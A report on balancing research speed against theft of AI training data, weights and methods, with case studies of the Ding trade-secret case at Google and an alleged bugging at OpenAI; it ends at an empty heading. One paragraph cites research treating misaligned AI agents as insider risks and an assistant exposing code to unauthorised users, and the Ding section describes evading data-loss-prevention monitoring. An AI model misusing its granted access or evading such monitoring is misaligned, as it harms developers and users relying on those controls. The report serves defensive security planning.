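# Access to Training Data and Model Weights: Balancing Speed of Work Against Theft by Insiders and Third Parties

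## What can be stolen, who can take it, and why access is kept broad

Developers make an AI model by running a training program on a large body of data. The program adjusts a very long list of numbers, the model weights, until the model does its task well. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model without its developer. The developer also accumulates data, code and hard-won knowledge about which methods work, and a competitor, a criminal or a foreign government might want any of it.

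Staff reach most of this material through a data platform, the organisation's shared storage and query system. They work faster when they can open the material without asking permission. But anyone with that access can also copy or alter the material, and so can anyone who takes over their account. How tightly the organisation should restrict access depends on which asset is at stake, who could take it, and how much the restrictions would slow work.

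### The assets

Raw training data is bulky, and the text used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 was rumoured to exceed ten terabytes. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) points out that developers often scrape such data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so they never had exclusive control of it. A thief who copies scraped web pages saves some effort in collecting and cleaning them. But if a model is trained on private records such as hospital files, a leak harms the patients, who can't change their medical histories as they could a password.

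Labelled data is raw data to which people have added the right answer, or a judgement about which of two replies is better. It takes up far less space than raw data but costs more per item because people have to label it. The examples and the instructions to labellers also show what the developer wants its next model to do. Many people outside the company may need to see this data to produce it.

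The weights of a leading model fill terabytes. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense, along with the developer's monitoring and usage restrictions. The thief still needs hardware to run the model, which RAND in 2024 priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture (its internal layout), but an expert might infer that from the weights file. The file's size helps the defender, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a few pages of text. It also helps that most staff who use a model don't need permission to copy the file, since they only send the model inputs and read its outputs.

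Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, weaken that second advantage. Engineers use them to resume a run after a crash or to compare the model at different stages. A long run leaves many of them, and the late ones may be nearly as good as the finished model. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways around an otherwise sound defence, and a forgotten folder of checkpoints would fit that description.

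*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but the idea that makes it work may fit in a few sentences. Specialists at the study's workshop said that even something as important as the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Many people need this knowledge to do their jobs, including researchers, engineers who make models run efficiently and staff who maintain the machines.

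To use a stolen method, a thief still needs chips, data and capable engineers. With those, the method can improve every later model they build, whereas stolen weights become outdated. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. On that trend, a rival one year behind on methods needs roughly three times the computing power for the same result.

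A defence that relies on the size of a file can work well for weights but does nothing about a researcher who remembers the training recipe. Write access adds the separate danger of tampering, since someone who has it can corrupt a dataset or a training run without stealing anything.

### Who can reach them

Security specialists use the word "insider" in two ways. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) uses it only for a person who betrays an organisation's trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Since 2023, Britain's National Protective Security Authority has used it for anyone who has or had authorised access. The wider sense is better for discussing access rules, because a company has to write them before it knows who will betray its trust.

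An employee can copy files that his job already gives him access to, as the engineer Linwei Ding did at Google. Martin and Mercer add that insiders understand the organisation's security arrangements and may have authority over colleagues. An individual contractor can have much the same permissions for a shorter time, and problems often arise because the account stays open after the contract ends.

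Third parties are outside organisations that hold or can reach the assets. A vendor that labels data keeps some of it on its own systems, where the developer's permissions and logs may not apply. A cloud provider's staff maintain the machines that store the weights, and some of them may have the administrative or physical means to open the files, though they have no business reason to. An early customer that runs the model on its own hardware may hold a complete copy of the weights.

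An outsider with a stolen login can do whatever the account's owner can do. This is a large part of the reason to limit access even in a company that trusts its staff completely. RAND points out that measures against insiders, above all cutting the number of people authorised to access the weights, also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as insiders.

The evidence on which of these people pose the greatest threat to a developer is so far mostly expert judgement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists, who rated methods that exploit people as the most feasible: bribery, planted job candidates, and staff who say too much at a conference or over a drink. They also thought that exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees gave even an amateur a workable way to obtain a company's methods. These ratings don't show how often such thefts happen.

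AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks with software tools, now hold credentials too. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memo from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that anyone who deploys a model in a high-stakes setting should treat it as an insider risk, because it can do damage with its authorised access, by mistake or otherwise. They write about American government agencies, where most insider programmes define an insider as a person, so the vetting and monitoring that apply to staff may not cover an agent with the same permissions. Their evidence of deliberate misuse comes mostly from research settings, and they acknowledge that it may not predict behaviour in ordinary use. But access is a risk even without deliberate misuse, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a coding assistant with broad access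 to a company's code showing a user something that the user has no permission to see.

### Why researchers want broad access

A data scientist often cannot know in advance which data will matter. She may sample several collections, find most of them useless, and notice something odd in one that leads her to another. Least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access required for its task, suits this work badly because someone has to specify the required access before anyone knows what it is.

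Debugging is similar but more urgent. Suppose the error rate of a training run jumps overnight. The engineer on duty wants the batch of data that the program was reading at the time, the most recent code change and the last checkpoint from before the jump, which may belong to three different teams. While the engineer waits for permission, many expensive chips either sit idle or keep training a damaged model. Checkpoints also save time when nothing is wrong. A researcher with a new idea about the final stages of training would much rather start from a colleague's checkpoint than spend weeks producing one.

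According to RAND, most uses of weights do not require flexible permission to read the whole file, and a restricted software interface can let people work with a model while making it hard to copy. The experts RAND interviewed still disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. A good interface narrows that disagreement for weights, but it helps less with raw data, because a scientist exploring the data has to look at it.

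### What friction does

Research on office workers suggests that slow permissions weaken security somewhat, as well as taking time. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) reports interviews with 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or did not follow security policy. The employees weighed the effort and benefit to themselves, and the drawbacks and benefits they saw for the organisation. The paper proposes that managers treat employees' willingness to comply like money. It argues that people comply up to a certain point and then compliance falls away.

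Each control therefore delays work and also uses up the patience people need to follow other controls. A tedious approval for harmless data may lead someone to skip the approval that protects the weights. Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how much people will tolerate before they skip a control, or whether that limit is the same for everyone, so the idea of a budget for patience is best treated as a way of thinking about the problem.

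A larger study gives some idea of what people do once they pass the threshold. In *Learning from “Shadow Security”* (2017, first presented at a workshop in 2014), Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse analysed 118 interviews at one multinational company. Forty-seven people said security slowed their main work. Thirty-eight said slow IT support and slow access procedures sometimes forced them to devise their own solutions. Thirteen mentioned employees using colleagues' accounts, and twelve kept local copies of working files because the network connection was poor. One interviewee, complaining that systems "take ages to set up", described a new team member who used other people's logins until he got his own access about four months after joining, when he was about to leave.

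Of these 118 people, 108 said they took active steps to protect sensitive information. "Shadow security" is the paper's term for the precautions staff devise themselves when they find the official ones unworkable. For instance, one person who used an unencrypted memory stick made sure to delete the file afterwards.

Borrowed logins and local copies are among the worst workarounds for an AI developer. A borrowed login puts the wrong name in the access records, and the company's permissions no longer control who can use a local copy. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide for developers, recommends keeping weights on secure servers and off local devices.

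The study is limited because its subjects were volunteers from a single company, in jobs such as customer service, finance and network maintenance, and none of them appears to have trained models. The interviewers did not press anyone to confess, so the counts may well be too low. Bartsch and Sasse (2012), in *How Users Bypass Access Control*, reached similar conclusions about permissions, but they too report on 118 people at a multinational company. These are probably the same interviews, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmation. Bartsch and Sasse still offer useful advice. They recommend making permissions quick and simple to change, and treating password-sharing as a sign that the permissions are wrong.

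Nineteen interviewees also worried that access was poorly managed, and one knew of five or six former colleagues whose passwords still worked. The same company made newcomers wait months for access while leaving old permissions in place.

### The basic controls and the delay each one adds

Most of the measures that narrow access are simple, and their names are common in the field. Standing access, in the first row of the table, is the convenient default that the other measures limit or replace. How long each wait lasts depends on staffing and on how much of the process a company automates.

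| Term | Meaning | Example | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing access | Permission that stays on whether or not anyone is using it | An engineer can read every checkpoint for as long as she works at the company | None |
| Least privilege | Each person or program gets only the access its task needs | A labeller's account opens the current batch of images and nothing else | A new request whenever the task changes |
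| Just-in-time access | Permission granted on request for a set period, after which it lapses | An engineer gets four hours in a checkpoint folder to investigate a failed run | Minutes if software approves, hours or more if a manager does |
| Two-party authorisation | A sensitive action needs the approval of a second person | Nobody can copy weights to a new server until a colleague agrees | Until the colleague answers, which is longest at night and at weekends |
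| Segregation | Separate data, projects or systems, so that access to one does not give access to the others | The image team cannot open the language team's code | A further request for anyone who needs both, and some duplicated work |
| Data loss prevention | Software that looks for sensitive material leaving devices or the network, and warns or blocks | The software stops an upload of source code to a personal storage account | None on most days; after a false alarm, the time a reviewer takes |
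| Audit log | A record of who reached what, when and from where | An entry shows one account opening hundreds of files from an unfamiliar address | Almost none for the user; the work falls on whoever reads the log |
| Egress limit | A cap on how fast data can leave a protected network | At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file needs about eleven and a half days to get out | Little for small files; an honest transfer of a large one is as slow as a theft |

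Of these controls, an audit log burdens researchers least, but it doesn't stop anyone by itself. It helps if someone reads it in time, or if staff believe that someone will. Segregation is among the most burdensome. It limits what any one person can take, but it also prevents teams from seeing solutions that other teams have already found, a loss that isn't captured by measuring how long researchers wait for access.

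Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection. They place just-in-time access, data loss prevention and formal segregation at the third level, where they expect staff to begin to notice the constraints. They place approval by two people at the fourth, where a company has to change how it works. The specialists they consulted mostly agreed that the heavier measures are expensive, but disagreed about whether a given company's secrets justify the expense.

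### An illustrative calculation

The figures that follow are illustrative and describe no real company. Suppose that 1,000 people have standing access to a model's weights and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing them in a given year, independently of the rest. The chance that nobody does so is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 90.5%. The chance of at least one theft is therefore

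1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

If the company cuts standing access to 50 people, the same formula gives about 0.5%.

The other 950 people now have to request access. If each of them makes 50 requests a year, they make 47,500 in total. If each request takes two hours to approve, they wait 95,000 hours a year, or 100 hours per person. If software checks and approves each request in five minutes, the total falls to about 4,000 hours, or a little over four hours per person.

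Both versions reduce the chance of theft by nine percentage points. At 2,000 working hours to the year, the slow version takes up about 47 person-years of staff time annually and the fast one about two. On this arithmetic, the slow version is worthwhile only if a theft would do the company more harm than losing roughly 530 person-years of work, while the threshold for the fast one is about 22. The speed of approval affects the case for restriction more than any plausible disagreement about exactly how many people should be on the list.

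The calculation leaves out a lot. It counts all thefts equally, although losing a company's best model is far worse than losing an early checkpoint. It treats waiting as wasted time, although people can often do other work, and it omits the chips that may sit idle meanwhile. It also assigns everyone the same risk, although a few people may account for most of the danger. If they are among the 50 who keep their access, the cut reduces theft much less than calculated.

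The 0.5% estimate also assumes that the 950 people who must request access pose no risk. Suppose each approval lasts four hours and each person asks 50 times a year, which gives them access for a tenth of their working hours. If the chance of theft is proportional to hours of access, the yearly figure rises to about 1.4%. Even that may be too low, because someone planning a theft needs only one approval and will have a plausible reason ready. Against such a person, requiring a request mainly adds a record and a chance for somebody to notice.

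Reducing the number of accounts with standing access leaves fewer passwords worth stealing, so the restriction is more valuable than calculated. But a two-hour wait gives people a reason to share the passwords that remain. In interviews by Kirlappos and colleagues, 13 of 118 people mentioned borrowing logins. If the 950 people without standing access did so at that rate, about 105 more people would in effect have it. The chance of a theft would then be about 1.5%, and the log would record anyone using a borrowed login as the account's owner.

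## Google: an engineer who copied files he was allowed to read

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 he spent about a year copying internal documents into his own cloud storage while he arranged a second career in China. His job allowed him to read the documents he copied. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August. Ding is appealing the seven theft convictions, which still stand.

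The documents Ding copied described Google's chips and the software that runs its data centres, which Google uses to train models such as Gemini. They contained no model weights, so nobody could run Gemini from them. But Ding was trying to start a company that would build a similar data centre, and prosecutors argued that the documents would let such a company skip much of the design work.

### His access and his uploads

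Ding wrote software that helped GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that Google buys from another company) run machine learning efficiently. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the job gave him permission to read confidential material on the data centres' hardware and software and the AI models they supported. This access was convenient because an engineer who has to get thousands of chips working together often has questions about parts that other people built, and opening a design document is quicker than finding its author.

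Ding may still have been allowed to read more than his job required. At least three of the indictment's seven categories of secrets concern the TPU, or tensor processing unit, a chip that Google designs itself. Ding's work centred on GPUs, so a stricter version of least privilege might have kept the TPU's internal specifications from him, though he would have had to request access each time a task involved both. He would then have had less to take, but he could still have copied the GPU documents, because a rule about who may read a file does not stop a permitted reader from copying it.

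Ding's uploads began on 21 May 2022. About three weeks later, the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing company, emailed him about a post as chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and met investors there on Rongshu's behalf. According to the indictment, the last upload in this series was on 2 May 2023. By the end of that month he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to develop software to manage large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

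Accounts of how much he took differ, mostly because they count different things. The first charges, announced in March 2024 in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, covered more than 500 files. By 2026 the government's total was 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The Justice Department's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, lists more than 2,000 pages, uploaded between about May 2022 and April 2023. That figure probably covers only the 105 documents that prosecutors presented as trade secrets. Even 14,000 pages are small compared with terabytes of weights, so an egress limit designed to protect weights would hardly have slowed him.

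### How the copying got past the monitoring

The indictment lists Google's controls at length, which prosecutors had reason to do because the law required them to show that Google protected its secrets. Guards and cameras watched the buildings, and some floors opened only to certain badges. Google checked the identity of every device before it could join the corporate network, and staff needed a second proof of identity to log in. Data loss prevention software monitored and logged certain transfers in and out. Other logs recorded what staff did on the network, including uploads to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. Google also automatically limited network access for staff travelling to certain countries, including China, North Korea and Iran.

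Much of this keeps out people who do not work at Google. Ding could pass the identity checks because he was using his own account. Data loss prevention was the control best suited to stopping an employee, but he got round it by copying material from the source documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those to a personal Google Cloud account. A Google security manager testified that the cutting and pasting stripped out information identifying Google as the author, according to *USA v. Ding*, Law360's running record of the case.

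Software of this kind can recognise a sensitive file by reading a label attached to it, comparing it with stored fingerprints of known documents, or searching its text for phrases that suggest sensitive content. Pasting text into a new file removes the label and defeats a fingerprint of the whole file. A text search can still work after pasting, but it is also likely to interrupt honest work, since engineers use the same vocabulary in harmless messages. Blocking all uploads to personal accounts would have closed Ding's route, but it would also have annoyed everyone who uses such an account for innocent reasons. Many of the employees Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed had devised their own ways round slow systems, which suggests that some people would look for another route.

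Google's logs did capture the uploads. Google found them there in late December 2023, nineteen months after the first one.

### December 2023

On 24 November 2023 Ding presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, at a conference run by the startup programme MiraclePlus. A few days later he circulated a company document that mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". On 2 December, while in China, he uploaded more files from Google's network to a second personal account. Google noticed this upload, unlike his earlier ones.

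A Google investigator questioned Ding on 8 December. Ding said he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving. He signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any non-public information from his job. He did not mention the more than 1,000 files in the first account. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. He also downloaded the earlier files to his personal computer. The Justice Department dates this to less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he did it after signing the statement.

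About three days later Google learned of the Beijing presentation. It suspended his access, locked his laptop remotely, searched his past activity and found the year of uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

The indictment gives enough dates to set each trace beside Google's response.

| Date | Trace | Google's response |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Uploads to a personal account, in the network logs | Found them in a search on about 29 December 2023 |
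| October 2022 to March 2023 | Almost five months in China | None that prosecutors describe |
| 24 November 2023 | A presentation to investors as Zhisuan's chief executive | Learned of it about five weeks later |
| 2 December 2023 | An upload from China to a second personal account | Questioned him on 8 December and accepted a signed statement |
| 4, 6 and 8 December 2023 | His badge scanned at a US office while he was in China | Checked the camera footage on about 29 December |
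| 26 December 2023 | Resignation | Suspended his access about three days later, after hearing of the presentation |

Google collected badge and login records in one database, which both software and analysts reviewed. If an employee's badge opened a door in one place while his account connected from another, the system would raise an "Impossible Location Signal" and notify the security team. In December Ding had a colleague scan his badge so that he would appear to be at the office. If he also connected from China on one of those days without hiding his location, his badge and login records would have shown the kind of mismatch the system looked for. Prosecutors did not say whether the system raised an alert.

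The interview on 8 December was probably Google's best chance to connect the other warning signs. Google knew by then that Ding had sent company files to a personal account, and that day someone else was scanning his badge in the United States. A search of his earlier transfers would presumably have revealed the uploads, as it did three weeks later. It would have come too late to prevent them, but before the flight booking and the download. Google seems to have treated the upload as a single lapse with a believable explanation. Ding's job at Zhisuan made that explanation unbelievable, but Google didn't know about the job because it relied on staff to declare outside work and he had not done so.

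Searching one engineer's history takes an investigator a few hours or days and doesn't delay anyone's research, but deciding whose history to search is much harder.

### Two thieves among 20,000 staff

Suppose a company has 20,000 staff, two of whom are stealing documents. It buys software that flags 90% of thieves and only 1% of honest people. The expected results are:

2 × 0.90 = 1.8 thieves flagged

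19,998 × 0.01 ≈ 200 honest people flagged

The chance that a flagged person is a thief is therefore 1.8 ÷ 201.8, or about 0.9%. Investigators would have to look into about 112 people for each thief they found.

Whether a company can handle these false alarms depends on how often the software runs. At ten hours a case, checking the alarms from a single round takes about 2,000 hours, which is one analyst's working year and little compared with a decade of chip design. But if the software runs every week and flags 1% of honest staff each time, it produces about 10,400 false alarms a year, and checking them at the same rate would take 52 analysts. A smaller team would have to close most cases quickly, often on the basis of an explanation like the one Ding gave on 8 December.

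The problem is old in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson worked through similar arithmetic for software that detects break-ins. He concluded that such software is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

The invented 90% detection rate is also generous, because a thief who knows what the software looks for can avoid detection, as Ding did. If the software flags only 30% of thieves, the company would still get 200 false alarms but catch an average of 0.6 thieves.

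A company can improve the odds by looking at a group in which thieves are more common, or by waiting for a second warning sign before it investigates. The table keeps the original rates and adds more invented numbers. Its second row assumes that 2,000 people leave in a year, including one of the two thieves.

| Check | Honest people flagged | Thieves flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a thief |
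|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, one warning sign | 200 | 1.8 | 0.9% |
| Leavers only, one warning sign | 20 | 0.9 | 4.3% |
| All staff, two unrelated warning signs | 2 | 1.6 | 45% |
| All staff, two signs, where a tenth of the honest people who show the first also show the second | 20 | 1.6 | 7.5% |

The third row's good result depends on the two signs being unrelated among honest people, and they often won't be. An engineer visiting her parents in China may log in from an unusual address and send a few files to a personal account because her access to the company's network is restricted, so one innocent trip produces both signs. A rule based on travel to particular countries would also put most of its false alarms on staff with family there, who may reasonably resent it. Signs closer to the theft itself, such as opening many documents outside one's own project and then uploading files of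 a similar size, should do better, though they take more work to set up.

### Staff who are about to leave

People who leave for a competitor have a motive to take documents and little time to do it. Hanley and Montelibano (2011), of Carnegie Mellon University's CERT centre, studied its collection of insider crimes and found that many insiders who stole their employer's information took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. They recommended searching the logs for that period. Thefts by people who stay are probably under-represented, because the collection includes only thefts that somebody discovered, and a resignation may itself prompt the search that uncovers one.

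A search limited to the last 30 days can still miss a departing employee's theft. In the earlier lawsuit *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al*, Waymo, a self-driving car company with the same parent as Google, relied on evidence that its engineer Anthony Levandowski downloaded over 14,000 confidential files before he left to start his own business. Waymo's complaint dates the download to mid-December 2015, about six weeks before he resigned, so a 30-day search would have missed it.

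A search of Ding's last 30 days would also have missed most of what he did. His main series of uploads ended almost eight months before he resigned, so the search would have found only the upload of 2 December, which Google already knew about. A departure is a good time to search, but the search has to go back much further than a month, and the company has to have kept the logs. These searches don't slow anyone's research. With the numbers in the table, software would check 2,000 leavers a year and analysts would look closely at about 21 of them, which would take about 210 hours at ten hours each.

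Some companies also cut off access as soon as someone resigns. This makes it harder for the person to hand over unfinished work, and it doesn't stop them from keeping files they copied before resigning. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that he copied confidential files shortly before resigning to join OpenAI. xAI says it discovered the copying when it reviewed its security logs after he left. The complaint gives only one side, but if it is accurate, xAI's review caught the copying far faster than Google's did, though still too late to keep the files inside the company.

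### "Reasonable measures"

Once someone has taken documents out of a company, the company depends on the courts, and its own access rules become part of the case. US law protects information as a trade secret only if the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and the information is valuable because others do not know it. If a company lets almost all its staff read a document, the defendant's lawyers can argue that it did not take such measures.

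In closing arguments, Ding's lawyers told the jury that over 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). They added that some of the documents had no confidentiality notice and that the company's labeling system made no sense. In their opening statement, they gave the example of a cartoon marked "Confidential", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). They also argued that Google had already published much of the technology in patents, and that isolated documents were worth little without the infrastructure on which Google had spent billions of dollars.

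In the indictment, however, prosecutors stated that Google restricted the secrets to a subset of employees whose duties related to them. Both descriptions could be partly true, since the other one covers only "many" of the 105 documents and Google may have guarded some of the rest closely. Prosecutors could also point to the logging, the confidentiality agreement that every employee signed and the regular training, but a company can have all of those and still let its engineers read widely.

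Before the trial, Judge Vince Chhabria limited expert testimony about this choice. According to MLex's *US partially wins bid to bar IP expert testimony* (2025), he allowed James Pooley, an intellectual property lawyer, to testify about best practice and the trade-offs companies face when they design protection for their secrets, but not to give an opinion on Google's own practices.

Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the jury convicted Ding on every count after three hours. In its February motion for an acquittal or a new trial, quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026), the defence pointed out that the jury found 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets unproved, which leaves 15. Each theft count covered one category of secrets, so a few proven secrets were enough to convict him on all seven.

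Google's open access may not explain the 97 failures, because the defence gave the jury several other reasons to reject a document, including the patents and the lack of value. The failures do suggest that prosecutors may fail to prove that most of the documents they call secret are secret, even against a defendant who plainly copied them. Accurate labels are a precaution that doesn't make engineers wait for permission. They help monitoring software recognise a document and help prosecutors show that the company regarded it as secret.

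### Fourteen convictions, then seven

The espionage charges failed over what Ding intended when he copied the files. To prove theft of trade secrets, prosecutors had to show that he meant to benefit someone other than Google. To prove economic espionage, they also had to show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controlled. Most of their evidence for this came from the autumn of 2023, when he was courting Chinese state bodies as possible customers and applying to a government-sponsored talent programme, but he had finished the main uploads that spring.

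To close the gap, prosecutors argued that he had planned to work with state bodies from the start, and that the download to his own computer in December 2023 was part of the same crime. Chhabria was unconvinced at a hearing in June 2026. He told them that the theft was complete by April 2023, and asked how downloading the same files in December could be the same crime.

In mid-June, the judge rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. On 29 June, he denied Ding an acquittal or a new trial but left the question of espionage for later. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Ding's lawyers had argued that he copied the files as personal notes to retain knowledge of his work, The Wire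 China reported.

On 20 August Chhabria acquitted him of all seven espionage counts. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", a phrase quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. But Chhabria held that the evidence supported the theft verdicts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Those verdicts require that the secrets were properly protected, so Chhabria must have thought a reasonable jury could find Google's measures adequate for at least some of the documents. This is one trial judge's view of one company's measures, and an appeal court may disagree.

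The economic espionage conviction no longer stands, but much of the online material about the case ends with the January verdict. In the Justice Department's announcement, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day and two years of supervised release. Business Today (2026) reports restitution of more than $189,000 and a fine of $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Levandowski, who pleaded guilty to one count over the self-driving files, was sentenced to 18 months and had to pay over $756,000 in restitution, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump later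 pardoned him. Neither outcome seems likely to deter someone who expects to build a company on what he takes.

Ding's appeal was pending when the US government imposed sanctions on his business network on 19 October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) names the five targets as Zhisuan, the investment firm behind MiraclePlus, two of that firm's funds and a partnership owned by one of the funds. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. The espionage acquittal did not prevent the sanctions, because the government acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which covers those who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets.

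## OpenAI: a recorder in a meeting room and the separation of projects

Linwei Ding took documents describing Google's methods, but people at AI companies also share much of what they know by talking. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with secretly recording, or trying to record, conversations in an executive meeting room. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has heard the case. The account of his actions below comes from prosecutors, the FBI and OpenAI.

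### The recorder

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI in July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found the recorder on about 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room. OpenAI concluded that someone had put it there about two days earlier. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan was not authorized to enter the room or join the meetings.

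Much of the evidence comes from cameras and logs. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports from an FBI affidavit that about six weeks earlier the engineer had asked an AI assistant inside OpenAI which rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met. Cameras elsewhere in the office recorded him near the room on ten days in September, though ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports half a dozen occasions. OpenAI installed a camera in the room only after the discovery, and on 5 October it filmed him checking behind the television. The same day, security staff found a second recording board in a bag he had left in a printer room. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Saudi Arabia on a one-way ticket, and OpenAI dismissed him.

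OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That list leaves out research ideas and business plans, which a recorder in that room would have picked up. Nobody knows what this one captured, because OpenAI could not recover or decrypt any of the files on the recorder's memory card.

In November prosecutors said they had also found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including recordings of dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many of them about "what may be trade secrets". Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) relays this from CNBC. Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he uploaded files to Dropbox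 and photographed confidential files. If the recordings do cover the whole of September, the device behind the television can't have made most of them unless it was somewhere else in the earlier weeks.

Alfozan entered his plea on 6 November. He faces one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Prosecutors have a simpler task than they had with Ding because interception law protects conversations that people reasonably expect to be private. They don't have to prove that any remark was a trade secret or that OpenAI guarded it well.

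Nobody has proven that he was working for anyone. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered him held without bail on 19 October because he might flee, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Prosecutors had pointed to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. But Constantin (2026) noted in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that nobody had alleged that a foreign government directed him. In a November motion, the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over.

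Tse changed his mind on 24 November and allowed Alfozan's release with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reported that Alfozan had to put up half of a $1 million bond and that three friends guaranteed the rest. The next day prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

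### Access to the room

Ding had permission to read what he copied, whereas Alfozan, if the allegations are right, recorded meetings he had no permission to hear. His job let him walk around the office and ask the internal assistant about rooms. Both are ordinary conveniences, and anyone arranging a visit might ask where partners usually meet.

Only executives and their assistants could book the room, but a booking rule doesn't stop other people from opening the door. The film of 5 October shows that he could get in that day. By then OpenAI was watching the room and may have left it open on purpose, so the film is weak evidence of how well the door was normally secured. However, someone did get in to plant the recorder.

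Securing a single room takes little time or effort. A lock that opens only to certain badges delays each executive by a few seconds. The assistant could withhold details of executive rooms from people who can't book them, which would hardly inconvenience anyone. Regular searches for hidden devices take some staff time but don't delay research. The case for a permanent camera is weaker, because it may film whiteboards and screens, and anyone who can watch the footage then has access to the meetings.

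It is much harder to protect every corridor, lunch table and video call where researchers talk about their work, and those conversations may be as useful to a rival as anything executives say.

### Why methods are harder to protect than weights

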